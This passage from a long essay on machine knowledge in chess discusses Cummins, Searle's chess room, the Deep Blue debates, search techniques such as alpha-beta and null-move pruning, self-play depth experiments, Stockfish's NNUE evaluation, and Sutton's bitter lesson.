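| A goal that CHESS constructs during play | Delete the goal from its memory |
| The order in which CHESS considers its pieces | Reduce the reward for aggression in the opening |
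| The opponents' replies | Choose opponents who reply differently |
| An instruction to deploy the queen early | Remove the instruction |

In the third case the habit disappears although CHESS hasn't changed. So a researcher who watched only games against strong opponents could easily credit the program with a belief it doesn't have.

### Executing a rule and knowing it

Cummins argued that being programmed to deploy its queen early does not mean CHESS believes it should, and used a program for diagnosing faulty appliances to explain why. Most people know that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in. When one doesn't start, they reason from this fact and decide to check the plug. An expert skips the reasoning and follows a rule to check the plug whenever an appliance doesn't start.

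A system can have this rule in two ways. It can store the rule in memory and consult it. Cummins accepted that such a system knows what to do, but added that this doesn't give it the non-expert's knowledge. The non-expert knows a fact about appliances and still has to work out the right action from it. Or the system can carry out the rule as an instruction in its program, without representing it. Cummins compared this to a rubber band, which conforms to the rule "if pulled, then stretch" without knowing it.

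CHESS does represent some things, including the positions of the pieces, which it updates when its opponent moves, and the fact that the game is at an early stage. It can use these representations as premises in reasoning and, if it can learn, weigh evidence for or against them. It can't do either with the instruction about the queen. CHESS acts on the programmer's belief that the queen should come out early, but Cummins concluded that we should not say CHESS itself thinks, believes or knows this.

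Cummins considered the reply that CHESS has procedural knowledge, or know-how, because it executes the rule. He accepted that people talk this way about thinking systems, but pointed out that nobody says a rubber band knows how to stretch. Any copy of the program stored on a disk inside the computer doesn't show that CHESS knows the rule either. The copy is data for the interpreter, the separate software that reads and carries out the instructions. CHESS never reads it, and there would be no copy if engineers built CHESS directly into circuits.

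So Cummins held that knowledge or belief requires a representation of the world that can serve as a premise and be assessed against evidence. He called these "at least the salient necessary conditions" and didn't claim that they are sufficient. He also insisted that the information in executed rules is essential to explaining behaviour, because without rules to execute, a system could neither construct representations nor act on them.

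Cummins's view has the odd consequence that a person can lose knowledge by getting better at chess. A player might at first consult the rule about the opposition and, after years of practice, apply it without thinking. If practice has turned the rule into something like an instruction, she no longer knows it. Cummins accepted this, writing that knowledge which becomes an instruction ceases to be knowledge. Ryle would say that she now has the kind of knowledge that matters, and Stanley and Williamson would point out that people act on facts all the time without consulting them.

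They might all still agree about CHESS. Ryle required the ability to correct one's own lapses, and CHESS lacks it. Because its instruction is fixed, it will keep bringing out its queen however often opponents chase the piece. The experienced player can still notice that her habit fails when the pawn is on the edge of the board.

### What this implies for learned weights

Cummins was writing about programs that people wrote by hand. Nobody wrote a trained network's weights, so applying his distinction to them goes beyond his text.

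The weights resemble instructions in one respect. When a network evaluates a chess position, the computer multiplies and adds numbers according to the weights. The network doesn't look up a statement about chess and reason from it. The software that runs the network, not the network itself, reads the file that stores the weights, just as the interpreter reads the program of CHESS. A habit such as bringing out the queen early may depend on very many weights that have other effects too, so the network may have no separate item to consult or reject.

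The weights do, however, come from something like evidence. AlphaZero's training adjusts them whenever the predicted result of a game differs from the actual one. Cummins qualified his mention of evidential assessment with "if CHESS is a learner", and a network in training is a learner. But the training algorithm makes the adjustments, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. If we treat the network and its training algorithm as one system, that system revises its weights in light of results, though it still can't use the weights as premises. The finished network alone can neither revise its weights nor use them as premises.

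The activations are a better place to look for knowledge in Cummins's sense, because the network constructs them afresh for each position. In the king-and-pawn ending, an early layer might compute that White has the opposition, and later layers might use this to compute that White wins. The intermediate result would then work much like a premise. So even if none of the weights counts as knowledge, a network could construct knowledge by executing them, much as CHESS constructs a representation of the board by executing its instructions. Researchers can use probes and interventions to investigate whether any network does this.

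Search may supply some of the evidential assessment that a finished network lacks. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program can reject a move that the network favoured if the simulations lead to bad positions, so it treats the network's output as a provisional estimate. This does not correct the network itself, which will make the same mistake in the next game. Stockfish goes slightly further, because its corrections carry over to later scores in the same game. A network with search therefore meets Cummins's conditions for knowledge better than the same network alone, whatever its playing strength.

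### Searle's chess room

Cummins allowed that CHESS represents the positions of its pieces, but the philosopher John Searle denied even this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. Two years later, in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued that Kasparov had been playing chess but Deep Blue had not. He said Kasparov was looking at a board and trying to find a move, while Deep Blue was manipulating symbols. Its programmers used the symbols to stand for pieces and moves, but the symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

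To support this, Searle adapted his best-known argument, the Chinese room of 1980. Imagine that a man who doesn't know how to play chess is locked in a room. People hand him symbols that, unknown to him, represent chess positions. He looks up what to do in a rule book and hands back other symbols. If the rule book is good enough he wins his games, and people outside conclude that he understands chess, but he doesn't. In steps, the argument runs:

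1. The man carries out the chess program.
2. The man does not understand chess.
3. So carrying out the program is not enough for understanding chess.
4. So Deep Blue does not understand chess merely because it carries out its program.

Searle argues that a program has only syntax, rules for handling symbols by their form. He thinks understanding also requires semantics, the meanings of the symbols, and that syntax alone can't produce semantics.

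The rule book could list an answer for every position, like Shannon's imagined dictionary, or it could tell the man how to search through continuations. The philosopher Ned Block thought that this kind of difference matters to whether a system is intelligent, but Searle's argument applies to both books. Searle also dismissed neural networks in a few sentences, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. If he is right, a tablebase, Deep Blue and AlphaZero all know nothing about chess, and we can't use his argument to say that one of them knows more than another.

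The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system may understand what he doesn't. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett observed that a person can enjoy a pizza although no part of the person does. He also suggested that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" made the rest of the system sound trivial, and that a man with the Library of Congress and its staff would be a fairer comparison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book had prompted Searle's remarks on Deep Blue, made a similar reply in the same magazine in 1999. He compared the man to a computer's central processor, and said that he himself understands English although none of his neurons do.

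Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole rule book and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. A defender of the systems reply can respond that the man's brain would now support two sets of abilities, one of which he might be unable to report on. But Searle only meant memorisation to illustrate a more basic complaint, that neither the man nor the larger system has any way to connect the symbols to what they stand for. He thought none of his critics had shown how the system could acquire one.

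This complaint is weaker for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for rain refers to something outside the room, which rules for combining words can't supply. A chess queen is whatever has the queen's role in the rules, whether it is made of wood, ink or electrical charge. Van Gelder (1997) pointed out in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that chess is a formal system in which nothing outside the board is relevant to the game. If a set of baseball plays followed exactly the same rules as Deep Blue's symbols, the players would be playing chess.

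So a system that handles the symbols correctly has much of what there is to know about a queen. It may still lack something, since the man in the room doesn't know that he is playing a game or that he is supposed to win it. A search program selects moves that lead towards checkmate, but Searle would say it only selects larger numbers, which people interpret as better positions.

Searle also accused his opponents of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest pizza, and he thought a simulation of thinking doesn't think. Dennett replied that a computer controlling an oil refinery really controls it. Chess is like the refinery because a legal game on a computer is a game of chess, and Kasparov really lost to Deep Blue. Searle accepted that Deep Blue is more intelligent than Kasparov in what he called an observer-relative sense, meaning that it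 produces better results for the people who use it, but he denied that it has any intelligence of its own.

### Meaning and consciousness

Searle claimed that a system can't know chess unless its symbols mean something to it. He also claimed that a system without consciousness has no real mental states. The two claims are easy to confuse, but the chess room supports at most the first. The man in the room is conscious and still knows nothing about chess, so a lack of consciousness can't explain his ignorance.

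Searle's wording sometimes separates the claims. In his reply to Kurzweil, he wrote that manipulating symbols doesn't amount to thought content, "conscious or unconscious". He also supposed that Kasparov had unconscious thoughts about the match. Elsewhere he argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious, which would link meaning to consciousness again. But this needs a separate argument, because the chess room doesn't show it.

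Searle made the claim about consciousness most clearly in a later review, which Hibbard (2014) quotes and disputes in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Searle asked who would care whether a computer that wins at chess is conscious, since the right behaviour is enough to win. But he thought a computer could not have a real motive, such as malice, without consciousness. Hibbard replied that a machine's behaviour can be dangerous whether or not the machine is conscious. Neither point settles whether a nonconscious chess program could know something.

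The two claims also call for different evidence. Some philosophers hold that an internal state gets its meaning from what it reliably tracks and how the system uses it. They could accept experiments on a network's activations as evidence that the network represents a chessboard. Searle would not, because he thinks the person who interprets the experiment supplies the meaning. Neither these experiments nor chess results would show whether the network is conscious. Searle admitted that he couldn't prove a computer isn't conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair isn't. None of the six conditions mentions consciousness, so meeting all of them wouldn't settle whether a system is conscious.

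### The 1997 debate over Deep Blue

AI researchers were divided about what Deep Blue's victory meant. AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection of workshop papers on the match, includes one titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?" Many commentators were sure that Deep Blue had no intelligence, because it searched millions of lines blindly without understanding any of them.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) called it a fallacy to argue that a program cannot be intelligent because it blindly follows rules. He reasoned that any explanation of intelligence must break it into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, since otherwise it would explain nothing. Each neuron in a grandmaster's brain works as blindly as Deep Blue does, so if blind steps ruled out intelligence, grandmasters would not be intelligent either.

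People often replied that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. McDermott asked how anyone could know that, since grandmasters are unaware of most of what happens in their own brains. He did think that grandmasters work differently from Deep Blue. But if much of their skill comes from comparing a position with 10,000 others they have studied, we call it insight because the right comparison just occurs to them. A computer using the same method would have to check the 10,000 positions one by one, and everyone would call that blind. Dennett made the same point in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, arguing that to say Kasparov uses intuition means only that Kasparov doesn't know how he gets his results.

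These arguments remove an objection to saying that Deep Blue knows chess, but they don't show that it does, since a pocket calculator also works by blind steps. McDermott's positive evidence was that chess masters could understand a log of Deep Blue's computations. IBM refused to give Kasparov such logs during the match, and McDermott compared handing them over to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy. Searle could answer that the masters supply the meaning when they read the log. The log is better evidence for Cummins's purposes, because it would record what the machine constructed during play and used to choose its moves, such as lines and their scores.

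McDermott concluded that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent and knew a great deal about a very narrow area. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He thought this narrowness kept Deep Blue from being truly intelligent.

Van Gelder gave Deep Blue more credit. He concluded that it contained a vast amount of chess knowledge and thought about its moves. A strong program has to ignore most lines, so it needs rules of thumb to decide which ones. For example, to find a checkmate, it can look first at the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. Deep Blue's programmers had spent years refining such rules with a grandmaster's help. Van Gelder thought the machine had what he called formal intelligence, which works in closed and exactly defined domains, but not the common sense people need for conversation or shopping.

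Cummins's distinction exposes a gap in van Gelder's argument. A grandmaster's knowledge went into Deep Blue's rules, but this shows only that the grandmaster knew something. If the machine only executed those rules, by Cummins's conditions it didn't know them. It may still have known facts about particular positions that it worked out using the rules, but van Gelder needed to show this separately.

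John McCarthy, another founder of AI, criticised Deep Blue from the opposite direction to Searle. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, didn't object to the idea that a machine could think about chess. He complained that chess programmers had substituted computer power for thought, and described three human methods that their programs did without:

- People consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes rejected good moves, and from about 1969 programmers relied on computer power to examine every move. (McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did ignore some moves deep in its search.)
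- People who have seen that a move fails in one position expect it to fail in similar ones, unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program did this, but the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts interact. McCarthy predicted that on a board 32 squares wide people would play almost as well as usual, while programs of the current type would be unable to search deeply.

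He also mentioned work by Barbara Liskov, who found that textbook advice on certain endings is closer to a way of telling whether one position improves on another, and doesn't tell a player which moves to make. McCarthy thought that AI would need such comparisons, but that programmers who cared only about winning tournaments had little reason to study them. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy remarked that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

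Van Gelder and McCarthy disagreed about Deep Blue partly over facts. Van Gelder thought its chess knowledge contributed even more to its strength than its speed did. McCarthy believed it used vastly more computation than champion-level chess requires, because its designers had left out so much of how people think. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only by finding better ideas.

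## Do search engines owe their strength to knowledge or to efficient search?

McCarthy's tournament on identical machines would stop programmers from winning with faster hardware, but it would not isolate chess knowledge, because a programmer could also win with a more efficient search. An engine's strength has at least three sources. Hardware speed determines how many positions the engine can examine in the time allowed, the search algorithm determines how deep it can search with that many positions, and the evaluation function determines how good the estimates are at the end of each line.

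Speed alone adds little depth to a search. If every position has *b* legal moves, a plain minimax search that evaluates *N* final positions reaches a depth of log *N* / log *b*. With 35 moves per position, typical of a middlegame, a machine has to become 35 times faster to look one ply further.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program search deeper on the same hardware by skipping lines that can't affect its decision. In Shannon's three-move example, Black's replies to move A lead to scores of +4, +1 and +6, so A guarantees White +1. The replies to B lead to +9, −7 and +2. Once the program finds the −7, B can't be worth more than that to White, which is worse than A's +1, so the program can skip the +2. The first reply to C scores 0, also below +1, so the program can skip the other two. It still plays A, after examining six scores instead of nine.

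The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves:

| Order | Scores examined |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, with the replies in the order given | 6 |
| A, B, C, with Black's best reply to each move first | 5 |
| B, C, A, with the replies in the order given | 9 |

In 1975, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved how much work remains when the order is perfect. At a depth of *d* plies, alpha-beta must still examine

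*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. For three moves and two plies, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the table. For 35 moves and 8 plies, minimax examines 35^8 final positions, about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta at its best examines 35^4 + 35^4 − 1, about 3 million.

The number falls this far because, to show that a move is good, a program has to consider every reply but needs only one good answer to each. The tree therefore branches fully only at every other ply, and the program can search about twice as deep while examining the same number of final positions. None of this requires any knowledge of chess. Alpha-beta works in any game that minimax can handle, and always returns the same value as minimax.

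### Chess knowledge inside the search

To get near the best case, a program has to try the best move first in most positions, before it has worked out which move is best. Marsland and Björnsson describe how programs guess. Many bad moves lose to an obvious capture, so programs usually try captures early. They also keep a table of the best move found in each position already searched, and try that move first if the position comes up again. The "killer" heuristic stores moves that worked well elsewhere at the same depth, and the history heuristic adds to a move's score each time it turns out best somewhere in the tree.

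People tend to carry a conclusion over from one position to a similar one, a habit McCarthy found lacking in the programs of 1997. The killer heuristic is a crude form of this habit. The program tries the remembered move first, but it still has to check that the move works.

Programs also search to one ply, then two, then three, and so on, using each search to order the moves for the next. With 35 moves per position and ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9, so all the earlier searches together add only about 20% to the work of the last one.

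Null-move pruning relies on the assumption that in chess, some legal move is very probably at least as good as passing. Before trying the legal moves in a position, the program lets the side to move pass, which the rules forbid, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If that side is still doing well enough for a cutoff, the program abandons the position without trying any legal moves. In Marsland and Björnsson's version, the search after a pass is two plies shallower than the search after a real move, so with ideal pruning it takes about 1/35 as much computation.

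This works because having to move is rarely a disadvantage in chess. The exceptions are called zugzwang, and the king-and-pawn ending with Black to move is one of them. Black is losing but could draw by passing, so a program using the null move can wrongly conclude that Black has at least a draw, even if its search after the pass is perfectly accurate. Marsland and Björnsson report that most programs switched the null move off in endgames, where zugzwang is more common.

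Null-move pruning would be unreliable in checkers or Othello, where players often lose because they run out of safe moves. So a technique that seems only to make search more efficient can contain a fact about one game, and a second fact about when the first is unreliable. In Cummins's terms, the program executes these facts without representing them.

### PARADISE

In the late 1970s, David Wilkins tried to find out how far chess knowledge could replace search. His program PARADISE, which he described in *Using Patterns and Plans in Chess* (1980), had about 200 rules. When a rule's pattern appeared on the board, the rule recorded a concept that other rules could use, such as a threat or a piece that couldn't safely move. The program built plans from these concepts, such as giving check with a rook and, if the king captured it, using a knight to attack the king and queen at once.

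The search then followed the plan. PARADISE used its rules again only when the plan ran out or the opponent made an unexpected move, and it had no fixed depth limit. It typically examined tens or hundreds of positions to choose a move, and it found combinations as deep as 19 plies. With 35 moves per position, a full search to 19 plies would require alpha-beta to evaluate about 2.8 quadrillion final positions, even with perfect move ordering. At 200 million positions a second, that would take more than five months.

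The comparison favors PARADISE, because Wilkins gave it only sharp middlegame positions in which a strong tactic was available. Knowing that a position contains such a tactic makes it easier to find. The program's rules did not cover quiet positions or most endgames, and applying them was slow.

Other knowledge-based programs had the same trouble. In the panel discussion *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), the chairman, Robert Levinson, said that such programs had done badly because applying their knowledge took so much computation. Most had also dealt with only a small part of the game, which let their designers avoid the question of efficiency. Unlike the fast searchers, Levinson's own program, Morph, looked only one ply ahead and relied on patterns it learned from its own games. After running the full program for three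 months, he could report no more than encouraging signs. Wilkins, on the same panel, now thought Go was a better subject for research. He proposed a tournament in which programmers could not tailor an evaluation function to the game in advance.

Meanwhile, the programs that searched every move were winning. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs with special circuits for generating moves, won the 1980 world computer championship after a playoff against Chaos, which searched selectively. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, the program Blitz originally used an evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. A Cray supercomputer was fast enough for Blitz to stop using knowledge to discard moves and still keep much of its other chess knowledge, which took a lot of computing time.

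### What another ply is worth

Thompson measured the effect of depth directly, by having Belle play against itself with one side looking a ply further ahead. Everything else was the same, so any difference in results had to come from the search. Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs, and Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results:

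| Program | Year | Depths (plies) | Average Elo gain per ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 | 246 | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 | 217 | 20 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4–9 | 195 | 16 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4–9 | 232 | 16 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 4–9 | 228 | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 | 200 | 80 |

Two hundred points per ply is a large gain, equivalent to an expected score of 0.76. More surprisingly, the gain hardly seemed to shrink as the searches got deeper. If this continued, nobody would need to add more chess knowledge to a program, because faster machines would keep adding strength at the same rate.

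Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon built Lotech by removing chess knowledge from Hitech. Lotech gained more per ply than Hitech, as we would expect if search makes up for missing knowledge, but the matches were far too short to establish this. By Heinz's formula for the uncertainty of a match score, a program that scores 15 out of 20 has a true expected score between 56% and 94%, which is a lead of about 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments reliably measured the differences in strength.

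The apparently constant gain was also odd because researchers had not found it in other games. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, noted that each extra ply brings less benefit than the last in Othello and checkers. They argued that the same is true of chess, but that the effect doesn't show in programs searching up to nine plies because they make so many errors that another ply still has plenty to correct. Heinz reports that they also blamed the unusual length of self-play games, which would give the deeper program more chances to profit from its opponent's errors.

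### The trade-off curve

In a companion paper, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) drew a curve of the trade-off between the two, running from perfect knowledge with no search to exhaustive search with no knowledge. The king-and-pawn ending is a small example. A program that only counts material needs to search twelve plies, while a program with the full rule needs no search.

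Junghanns and Schaeffer supported their version of the curve with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, using a measure they called the "noisy oracle". In computer science, an oracle is a source of correct answers that come without an explanation, and a noisy oracle is sometimes wrong. They concluded that the earlier chess results were misleading, because the steady gain per ply came from peculiarities of chess and chess programs and did not show that search can replace knowledge at a constant rate forever.

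Heinz was not convinced that their evidence would survive strict statistical testing, so he ran a larger experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. It played 14,650 games in which one side searched a ply deeper:

| Depths | Deeper side wins | Draws | Deeper side loses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
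| 9 v 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain falls by half between the seventh ply and the twelfth. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gains at 9 to 12 plies were smaller than those at 6 to 8, which supports Junghanns and Schaeffer's prediction. Part of the fall is due to draws, which pull any score towards 0.5, but the deeper side's ratio of wins to losses also fell, from 5.6 at seven plies to 3 at twelve.

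Heinz tested only Fritz, and warned that his result might be a quirk of that program. The depths are also nominal, because Fritz extended some lines and cut others short, as it did in normal play. In a different kind of experiment, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and recorded how often each new ply changed its choice of move. From the ninth ply onwards, the rate stayed at around 15% to 17%. Deeper searches kept finding new moves, but the experiment didn't measure how much better those moves were. Heinz's falling scores suggest that many were only slightly better.

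### Deep Blue

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle became a thousand times faster. Belle searched about 160,000 positions a second and reached about eight plies. The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and, according to IBM, examined some 200 million positions a second, about 1,250 times as many. With ideal pruning, a speed-up of that size adds four plies, and Deep Blue did reach about twelve in three minutes, searching much deeper where moves were forced.

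We can use the self-play experiments to estimate how much those four plies should have added to Belle's rating of about 2250. Thompson's rate of more than 200 points a ply would put the new rating above 3050. Heinz's gains for the ninth to twelfth plies add up to 415 points, which would put it at about 2665. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, rates the best machine of 1997 at over 2700. The closeness of the Heinz estimate to that figure is only weak evidence that speed explains nearly all of Deep Blue's advance over Belle, because nobody knows how well self-play gains carry over to games against people, and Deep Blue's rating against Kasparov rests on very few games.

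Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, credited its success to more than speed. *Deep Blue* (2002) lists the chess chip, the parallel hardware, an emphasis on searching important lines more deeply, a complex evaluation function, and a database of grandmaster games. The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and people set most of their values by hand.

Such an evaluation would ordinarily make the search much shallower, because each position takes longer to score. Deep Blue avoided most of this loss of depth by evaluating positions in circuitry. A fast part of the chip computed the major terms in one clock cycle. A slower part scanned the board column by column for features such as pins, king safety and passed pawns, and the chip skipped it when the fast score was already decisive. The special hardware therefore both sped up the search and allowed the evaluation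 to include more knowledge, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed to Deep Blue's strength.

One move from the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov shows knowledge and search working together. In the second game, Deep Blue could win material with its queen, and Kasparov expected it to. Instead it played the quiet bishop move Be4, which restricted his counterplay. Kasparov said that only the top players in the world could find such a move, and hinted that a person had chosen it. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, give a simpler explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three. As the search deepened, the score of the queen move dropped, because Kasparov would get active play in return for the material. The bishop move kept the gains without allowing that play. Deep Blue needed a deep search to reach the relevant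 positions, and an evaluation that gave enough weight to Kasparov's activity in them. At the end of the same game, it allowed a draw by perpetual check that lay a few plies beyond its search. Kasparov didn't see the draw either, and resigned.

Expert knowledge did not always help. Schaeffer (1984) examined whether a program can have too much chess knowledge by matching programs with different amounts of it against each other. In the 1991 panel, Hsu reported that strong human players had revised the evaluation of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, several times without significant improvement, and that some of their changes made it play worse. He proposed that people should only specify which features matter, such as isolated pawns, and that the weights should be computed statistically from a large collection of games.

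Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in February 1996. From that August, IBM had the grandmaster Joel Benjamin work full-time on the machine's chess knowledge. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, after its speed had doubled and its evaluation had improved. The rematch's six games are too few to tell which change mattered more. Kasparov also lost the last game in 19 moves, after what Schaeffer and Plaat call a well-known opening blunder.

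### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that today's strongest engines, notably Stockfish, far exceed Deep Blue. Stockfish does so on an ordinary desktop computer while examining fewer positions per second than Deep Blue did, so its advantage has to come from software.

Until August 2020, Stockfish relied entirely on its handwritten evaluation. Its developers then added a small neural network, of a type called NNUE that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi (Japanese chess) in 2018. They left the rest of the program alone, so we know the large improvement that followed came from the evaluation. In 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, the version with the network scored 63% against the version with the handwritten formula, a gain of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 slower games on eight threads, it gained 89 points. Both matches had many times more games than Heinz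 requires.

The network takes longer to run than the old formula did, so the new version examined fewer positions per second, but it still won. This is good evidence that a better evaluation can more than make up for the resulting loss of search depth. A month later, the developers announced that Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11, where a game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. That comparison also includes more than seven months of other improvements, so the August tests better measure the effect of the evaluation.

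The network could improve Stockfish only because Nasu had designed it to be fast. In the 2020 version, each input stands for one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square. There are 41,024 inputs for each side, but only about 30 are on at any time. Each input has a list of 256 numbers, and the first layer adds together the lists for the inputs that are on. When a knight moves, one input goes off and another comes on, so the program subtracts one list and adds another instead of starting again. It repeats the full sum only when a king moves. The layers after the first have only 32 units each.

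An engine's evaluation has to be fast as well as accurate, because the engine runs it millions of times a second. NNUE is efficient in chess because each move changes very little of the board.

The developers trained the network on millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching to a moderate depth. As with AlphaZero, the network learned to approximate, without searching, results that once required a search. Stockfish then uses the network's scores in its own search, so it benefits from both the earlier searches and the present one. Researchers have looked for recognisable chess concepts inside the network, but we can conclude from the match results only that its scores are more useful to the search than the old ones.

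### Hardware against software

Several researchers have tried to work out how much knowledge and search each contributed over the whole history of computer chess. The causes Moravec lists include a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and "especially a ten-millionfold increase" in the number of lines of play that machines can explore. The ratings in his chart rise from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. A ten-millionfold increase is about 23 doublings, so even if speed accounted for the whole rise, each doubling would have added about 80 points.

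Katja Grace estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware accounted for roughly half of this. She described the estimates as very noisy. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). In their statistical models, computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. They also found that performance rises linearly only if computing power grows exponentially, as minimax would lead us to expect in chess.

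Such percentages are easy to misread. Computers became faster during the same decades in which programmers improved their methods, so a model that looks only at hardware and results will tend to credit hardware with some of the programmers' work. Researchers can reduce this problem by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. But even perfect measurements wouldn't give a single correct division, because hardware and software multiply each other's effects. Consider a machine that can afford 1.5 million final positions, and another that is 35 times faster:

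| | Slower machine | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimax | 4 plies | 5 plies |
| Alpha-beta at its best | about 8 plies | about 10 plies |

Going from the slower machine with minimax to the faster one with alpha-beta adds six plies. If the hardware improves first, it adds one ply and the algorithm adds five, but if the algorithm improves first, it adds four and the hardware adds two. Neither order is more correct, so Grace's "roughly half" is a useful sign that neither source was negligible, but it can't be a precise share.

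### Trading training for search

The trade-off curve has a modern counterpart, in which knowledge comes from training and researchers can measure both sides in the same unit. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many AlphaZero-style systems to play Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. Hex can't end in a draw, so draws don't compress Jones's ratings as they do in chess.

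Jones varied how much computation the systems received in training and how much they could spend on search during play, then looked for combinations that gave equal strength. Each tenfold increase in training allowed a system to manage with about one fifteenth of the search. So if a system needs 1,500 units of computation per move to reach a certain rating, a system with ten times the training needs about 100. In symbols, the search required is proportional to

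(training computation)^(−1.2)

since 10^1.2 is about 16. The trade stops when there is no search left to remove, and the system simply plays what its network suggests.

Whether it is worth training a system more so that it can search less depends on how often it will play. A developer trains the system once, but the system searches at every move, so heavy training suits one that will play millions of games. A system that will play one important match may do better to use the computation for search during the match.

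Jones used boards of at most nine by nine cells, and the amount of search that knowledge can replace may differ in other games. In chess, engines with good networks still gain a great deal from search, as tests of Leela and AlphaZero with and without it confirm. Still, Jones measured how much knowledge replaces how much search for a particular game and type of system, whereas Junghanns and Schaeffer could say only that the two substitute for each other.

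### Sutton's bitter lesson

The AI researcher Richard Sutton generalized from this history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually win by a wide margin. He named search and learning as the two methods that scale best. One of his main examples was chess, where most researchers had hoped to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov.

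Much of the record supports him. The selective programs of the 1970s lost to programs that examined every move, and PARADISE had no successors among the champion programs. In the 1991 panel, Schaeffer predicted that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the world champion "for a long time to come", and thought a program would still be easy to baffle even if it ran a thousand times faster. Tony Marsland, on the same panel, was more accurate, expecting the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a twelve-game match within twenty-five. Deep Blue beat the champion in their 1997 rematch. A network trained on computed scores eventually replaced the evaluation that experts had spent years writing for Stockfish.

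Deep Blue is a weaker example than Sutton suggests, however, because it contained thousands of features with values set by hand, and a grandmaster helped refine its chess knowledge for most of a year. Its chips could only play chess. Search may still have contributed more than these features did, but nobody has published a test with the evaluation removed that would settle the question.

Handwritten evaluation helped the strongest chess programs from the 1950s until about 2020. This is consistent with Sutton's claim, which concerns the long run, but a programmer who had followed his advice in 1980 and written no chess knowledge into his program would have lost for most of his career to those who did. Learning became competitive only when there was enough computation to train on. Hsu had the right idea about statistical weights in 1991, yet his own team's winning machine still depended on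 values set by hand. Learning succeeded earlier in Othello, where the program Logistello beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997 using an evaluation whose weights were statistically fitted to a large number of positions.

Stockfish's search is the hardest case to fit into Sutton's scheme. People still write its rules for pruning and extending lines, and many of these rules, like the null move, depend on facts about chess. But the developers test each proposed change rather than trust their own judgement. Volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the current version and the changed one, and the developers keep the change only if it passes a statistical test. A defender of Sutton could call this a general method in which people generate the guesses. A critic could answer that the method depends on people who understand chess programs to propose changes worth testing.

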